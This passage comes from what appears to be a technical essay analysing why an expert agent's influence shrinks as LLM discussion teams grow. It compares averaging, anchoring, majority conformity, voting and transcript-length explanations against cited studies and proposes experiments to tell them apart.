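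Let every non-expert have the same pull g, and let s(t) be the expert's share of their opinions after t rounds. The expert's own opinion never changes. A non-expert gives g to its starting opinion, which contains nothing from the expert. Of the remaining 1 − g, it gives a fraction d to the expert and 1 − d to the non-experts, including itself. So

s(t+1) = (1 − g)[d + (1 − d)s(t)]

The share stops changing when s(t+1) equals s(t), which gives

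s = (1 − g)d/[g + (1 − g)d]

The table compares teams with no anchoring to teams with g = 0.2. In both, each non-expert gives all members equal weight when averaging, so d = 1/N.

| Expert's share of the non-experts' opinions | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring, four rounds | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| No anchoring, long run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g = 0.2, four rounds | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
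| g = 0.2, long run | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With anchoring, the effect of team size no longer disappears in a long discussion, and most of it is already present after four rounds. This fits a footnote in which Pappu and colleagues report that their trends remained with additional rounds.

Whether 0.2 is realistic depends on the LLM and on what its prompt contains. When He and colleagues kept each agent's starting opinion in the prompt, they estimated average pulls from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. Some Moon teams used GPT-4o mini, and the Moon agents could also see their opening answers in the transcript. But with a pull of 0.02, the expert's long-run share would be 0.96, 0.92 and 0.86 in the three team sizes, so weak anchoring would produce little dilution.

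Anchoring makes the expert's share depend on team size only if the weights change as the team grows. If d stays at 0.4, then with g = 0.2 the expert's share is 0.62 at every size. Anchoring also makes less difference if the expert gives way as much as everyone else. When all members have the same pull and weight one another equally, the expert's share of the team's average opinion is 1/N, as it is without anchoring.

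Shared drift can limit a firm expert's influence much as anchoring does. With anchoring, the rest of the non-experts' opinion comes from their own starting opinions, so the influence weights still sum to 1 and the team stays within the convex hull. With drift, the rest comes from the LLM's default view, so the weights sum to less than 1 and the team can leave the hull. If the expert drifts as well, its starting opinion eventually loses all its influence, which cannot happen to an anchored expert.

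Suppose the expert puts the heating unit 12th, the non-experts first put it 4th, and the expert's long-run share is one half. With anchoring, the non-experts settle at 8. With drift towards a default view of 9, they settle at 10.5. But if the default view is also 4, they settle at 8 either way.

The Moon experiments are probably close to that last case, since the non-experts' uninformed starting rankings were presumably close to their LLM's default view. An experimenter could separate anchoring from drift by giving the non-experts opening rankings far from the default view. With anchoring, the final rankings would still depend on the assigned ones after a long discussion, whereas with drift that dependence would fade.

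## Other explanations for the effect of team size

An expert can lose influence in a larger team even if no agent averages. Agents may switch to whichever answer is most common, or the team may discard the expert's answer in a final vote. A bigger group may also settle more reliably on the answer its non-experts already lean toward, or agents may lose track of the expert's messages in a longer transcript.

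### Switching to the commonest answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, prove a theorem about teams whose members side with the most common answer. (The title refers to a 1913 study in which people pulling a rope pulled less hard per person in larger groups.) Suppose an agent disagrees with the most common answer and reads k peers in each round. Each peer who holds that answer has a chance α of winning the agent over, independently of the others. Agents who already hold the most common answer never leave it, and it stays the most common throughout. If all k peers hold it, the agent resists every one of them with probability (1 − α)^k, so it switches with probability

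1 − (1 − α)^k

An expert that disagrees with everyone else in an open discussion reads responses from k = N − 1 opposing peers. The table shows how often the expert gives in if α = 0.1.

| Team size | Peers who disagree with the expert | Gives in during one round | Gives in within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 4 | 3 | 27% | 72% |
| 8 | 7 | 52% | 95% |

Neither answer is more common in a pair, so the first row assumes that the expert treats its colleague's answer as the common one. The average over many runs could look like the decline in the DeGroot size curves, although no agent ever takes a middle position.

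Taken literally, the theorem fits the Moon results poorly. If agents in the majority never switch, an expert facing three non-experts who agree has no influence on them, and adding four more non-experts can't reduce that influence further. The team's error should rise as the team grows from two members to four and then stay level, but Pappu and colleagues describe a "consistent upward trend".

The theory explains the effect of team size better if the expert can persuade peers until it gives in, because in a team of eight it has about half as long to persuade twice as many peers as in a team of four. With α = 0.1, the expert gives in after 3.7 rounds on average when it has three peers, but after only 1.9 rounds when it has seven. To form a majority, it must persuade two peers in a team of four and four in a team of eight.

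### How strongly agents follow a majority

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of 1 to 30 agents on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and one set of math word problems. They used several models, but the figures below come from their main test case, teams of Qwen2.5-7B copies. Agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. In one control, each agent reread its own earlier answer instead. In another, it read answers to unrelated questions, matched in length to its teammates' answers.

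The table shows how many of the agents who started outside the majority had moved to its answer by the end. ("Majority" here means the most common first answer.)

| Questions | What agents read | Team of 5 | Team of 10 | Team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | Peers' answers | 38% | 53% | 62% |
| | Own answer | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | Peers' answers | 52% | 45% | 55% |
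| | Own answer | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| GSM-Hard (mathematics) | Peers' answers | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| | Own answer | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Agents followed the majority's answer far more often when they could read it, and on two of the three sets the majority had more influence in larger teams. But the increase is smaller than a constant α would produce. If every peer holds the common answer, the value of α that gives 38% in a team of five gives about 97% in a team of thirty, whereas the observed figure was 62%. Each extra peer seems to have less influence, as in Fukushima's single queries.

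Correct agents were also less likely than wrong agents to adopt an opposing majority's answer. In teams of ten, 60% of correct agents facing a wrong majority adopted its answer on MMLU-Hard, compared with 89% of wrong agents facing a correct majority. On the mathematics problems, these figures were 24% and 79%. An expert with good reasons might therefore keep its answer longer than expected from the single value of α.

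None of these teams had a designated expert. The main teams were made up of copies of one model with the same information, so an agent that was right on its own was mostly lucky. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave teams with a single outsider to future work.

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the expert's in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*. They gave medical exam questions to groups of three agents, which analysed each question alone, read a short summary of all three analyses, and answered again. When one agent was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, the correct agent switched to it in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Agents who were wrong and outnumbered switched only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases.

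Correct agents still switched answers about two thirds of the time when they read their colleagues' full analyses instead of a summary, so the summary didn't cause the switching. Whether an agent was outnumbered seems to have affected switching more than whether it was wrong. But Nguyen and colleagues never varied the size of the group, and a multiple-choice question has no middle answer for an averaging agent to choose.

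### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna summarise the effect of conformity as an effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much evidence as the actual team. If any two agents' answers have a correlation ρ, a team of N has an effective size of

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Thirty agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 are equivalent to about eight independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.85 they are equivalent to 1.2. If ρ doesn't fall as the team grows, this effective size can't exceed 1/ρ.

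They also estimated the effective size from the variety of a team's answers. This measure is 1 when all agents agree and N when all N agents give different answers. On MMLU-Hard, thirty agents that read one another's answers had an effective size of 1.12, and thirty that reread their own had one of 1.21. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 1.79 and 6.10. Much of the difference in mathematics comes from agents giving different wrong answers. If we count only whether answers are right, the effective sizes there were about 1.1 with peers and 1.4 without.

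Reading peers' responses also made little difference to accuracy. On the mathematics problems, thirty agents scored 26.4% when they read them and 28.2% when they didn't. A single agent scored 10% on its first attempt, so the gain came from answering again.

Effective team size measures how far a team has converged but not whose answer it converged on, so a low value is not evidence that an expert lost influence. A team that copies its expert perfectly has an effective size of 1, and so does a DeGroot team that has reached consensus. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe their simplest equation for growing agreement as in the spirit of DeGroot's model.

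### Voting

Non-experts can outvote the expert in a final vote even if nobody compromises or changes their mind. Suppose a question has two options, the expert is always right, and each non-expert is right 30% of the time, independently of the others. If everyone votes without discussion and a coin toss settles ties, a team of two is right 65% of the time, a team of four 44% and a team of eight 24%.

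Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting accounts for most of what teams gain from debate. They had five agents answer questions from seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after several kinds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 77% for a vote without debate and 74% for the best kind of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

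Voting helped these teams because their members were equally able and often right. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough team will almost certainly vote for the correct answer if every agent is more likely to give that answer than any other. A team with one expert can easily fail to meet this condition. If the non-experts tend towards the same wrong answer, then by the same reasoning a larger team is more likely to vote for it.

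Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer, adds one to that count each time it reads the answer, and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. They prove that in a fully connected team of identical agents, the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round.

This model resembles DeGroot averaging until the vote, which selects one answer. In expectation, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its own and its peers' old beliefs, and the weight on peers shrinks because the counts keep growing. In a team of five where each agent's counts initially sum to 5, each peer has a weight of 1/10 in the first round and 1/15 in the second. If all agents start with the same total, the expert's expected influence is 1/N.

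One variation of the experiment shows how much a team can lose when agents abandon correct answers. The experimenters used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, and average accuracy with Qwen rose to more than 82%, compared with 77% for a plain vote.

Voting alone is unlikely to explain the Moon results, because agents in the transcripts change their positions. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, teams that discussed the questions without knowing who the expert was also beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks. Most of the differences were small given that each benchmark had 100 questions, but on Humanity's Last Exam the teams scored 28% and the vote 14%. Discussion among strong, unequal models can evidently produce better answers than a vote.

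### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a coordination game in which agents meet in pairs and each choose one of two words, with no correct answer. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded how likely an LLM was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to determine the simulated agents' choices.

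With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. In a small group, a few early matches on either word can quickly fill everyone's memory. In a large group, these chance matches cancel out, so the outcome follows the LLM's systematic tendency.

The effect of group size was far from linear. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the LLM and the words. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". DeGroot averaging can't produce this reversal, because averaging identical preferences gives the same preference.

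An expert might lose influence in a similar way. A small team could settle on the expert's answer after a few lucky exchanges, while a larger team would more consistently settle on the answer the non-experts lean toward. But Flint and colleagues had no expert in their groups, and their agents interacted in pairs instead of reading a shared transcript. In the GPT-4o example, the results also changed fairly little between 3 and 10 agents. Their results are more useful as a reason not to extrapolate from teams of eight to teams of a hundred than as an explanation of what happens in a team of eight.

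### A longer transcript

Larger teams may be harder to coordinate. As a team grows, the transcript gets longer, but the expert writes no more messages. If all messages are equally long, the expert's share of the transcript in a team of N is 1/N. The expert's influence is also 1/N when everyone averages with equal weights, so the way the effect changes with team size can't distinguish the two explanations.

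The amount of reading grows much faster than team size. Each agent reads every earlier message before it speaks, which adds up to 44 messages read in a pair and 752 in a team of eight. If agents overlook parts of long transcripts, they would miss the expert's reasons more often in larger teams, even if they would otherwise follow the expert completely.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that teams do well on tasks they can split into separate parts, but that communication and coordination errors can make them worse at tasks whose steps depend on one another. Ranking is closer to the second kind, because moving one item up pushes others down. Eight agents editing the same list could easily undo one another's corrections.

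The control with unrelated answers gives some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect. On the mathematics problems, thirty agents who read unrelated answers were still equivalent to 6.4 agents in the variety of their own answers, compared with 1.8 for those who read their peers' answers. So a long prompt didn't make agents agree by itself. But Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's message to 120 tokens (roughly 90 words), which would have limited any problem caused by long transcripts. Their teams also had no expert whose message could get lost.

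The control in which all four Moon agents had the expert information shows only that discussion does little harm in a team of four whose members start in rough agreement. It couldn't show whether agents overlook the expert's reasons, because every agent already had those reasons in its own prompt. We would also expect this result from averaging, majority adoption or voting, since none of them does much harm when all the members start with good rankings.

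### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation for a team with one expert.

| Test | Averaging | Switching to the commonest answer | Voting, with no change of mind | Coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents end up on one item | Between the starting positions | At one of the starting positions | Where they started | Unclear |
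| More rounds | A firm expert gains influence | The expert gives in more often | No change | Probably more error |
| Varied non-experts instead of copies | Same influence for the expert | More influence for the expert | The expert's answer wins more often | Little change |
| Transcript length held constant | Size effect remains | Size effect remains | Size effect remains | Size effect shrinks |
| Expert's starting position moved by three places | Final positions all move by 3π_E | Some runs move by three places, others not at all | Some team answers move by three places, others not at all | Less movement in larger teams |

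Researchers would have to check final positions item by item, because a team can have an intermediate total error without compromising on any item. This happens if it uses the expert's position for half of the items and the non-experts' position for the rest.

In the groups of 25 agents that Fadel and colleagues studied, discussions often ended on one side, although the starting positions were balanced around neutral. Averaging with roughly equal influence should have left the groups near the middle. But in each of the 21 groups that agreed completely, all the agents ended at the same extreme of the scale. The agents' average distance from neutral, where 1 is the extreme, rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 when the same agents worked alone, so drift by itself doesn't explain the result. However, the scoring model tended to rate messages as slightly too extreme, and the discussions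 were about political topics and had no expert. The Moon transcripts contain many proposals for middle positions, which suggests that those teams behaved differently, but the teams' final positions may have differed from these proposals.

The most useful test may be one with no discussion rounds. Pappu and colleagues already have each agent's private ranking from before the discussion, so they could use these to compute a vote on every item at each team size without any new runs. If the shortfall grows as much with team size in these votes as it does after four rounds, discussion is not the cause of that growth.

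Limiting what agents read would also help distinguish majority-following from averaging. In the theorem about majorities, only the product of the number of peers and the number of rounds matters. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that combinations with the same product mostly led to similar levels of agreement. Suppose each agent reads only one randomly chosen peer per round. If agents follow the majority, an expert facing unanimous non-experts should hold out equally often in teams of four and eight. If everyone averages with equal weights, the expert's long-run influence should still fall from 1/4 to 1/8.

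Copies of one non-expert form a majority against the expert from the start, whereas varied non-experts might rank the heating unit in seven different positions. The experimenter should assign rankings that are equally inaccurate on average but wrong about different items. Mixing models may not create enough variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined three families of models, the effective size of a 30-agent team on MMLU-Hard rose only from 1.12 to 1.34. The test also has to measure influence as well as error, because varied errors partly cancel in an average even if π_E stays the same.

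An experimenter could test the effect of transcript length by padding a pair's transcript with neutral text until the expert has written only an eighth of it. If the pair still does as well as before, the expert's small share of the text does not explain why a team of eight does worse.

The most direct test is to measure π_E itself. One set of teams would have an expert whose information puts the heating unit 12th, and another set would have an expert whose altered information puts it 9th. Everything else, including the non-experts' opening rankings, would stay the same. If the members' average final position is 8.0 in the first set and 7.1 in the second, the expert's influence is 0.9/3, or 0.3. Any drift that doesn't depend on the expert's position affects both sets equally, so it disappears from the difference. (After only four rounds, this measures the expert's influence so far, which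 may differ from its long-run value.)

An average of 0.3 could also arise if 30% of the teams adopted the expert's position and the rest ignored it. The spread of results would distinguish this from averaging, which should shift every team's final position by about 0.9 places when the expert moves three. Under majority adoption, some teams should move the full three places and the others should stay where they were. Moving the expert by six places instead of three would test linearity, since the final average should then move twice as far.

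These measurements would need many more runs than the original size test. If the final average varies between runs with a standard deviation of two places, 200 runs at each starting position would estimate the expert's influence to within about 0.13. That is enough to distinguish an influence of 0.50 in a pair from 0.125 in a team of eight, but not 0.25 in a team of four from the team of eight's 0.125. Shifting several items in each ranking would make the estimate more precise without adding runs.
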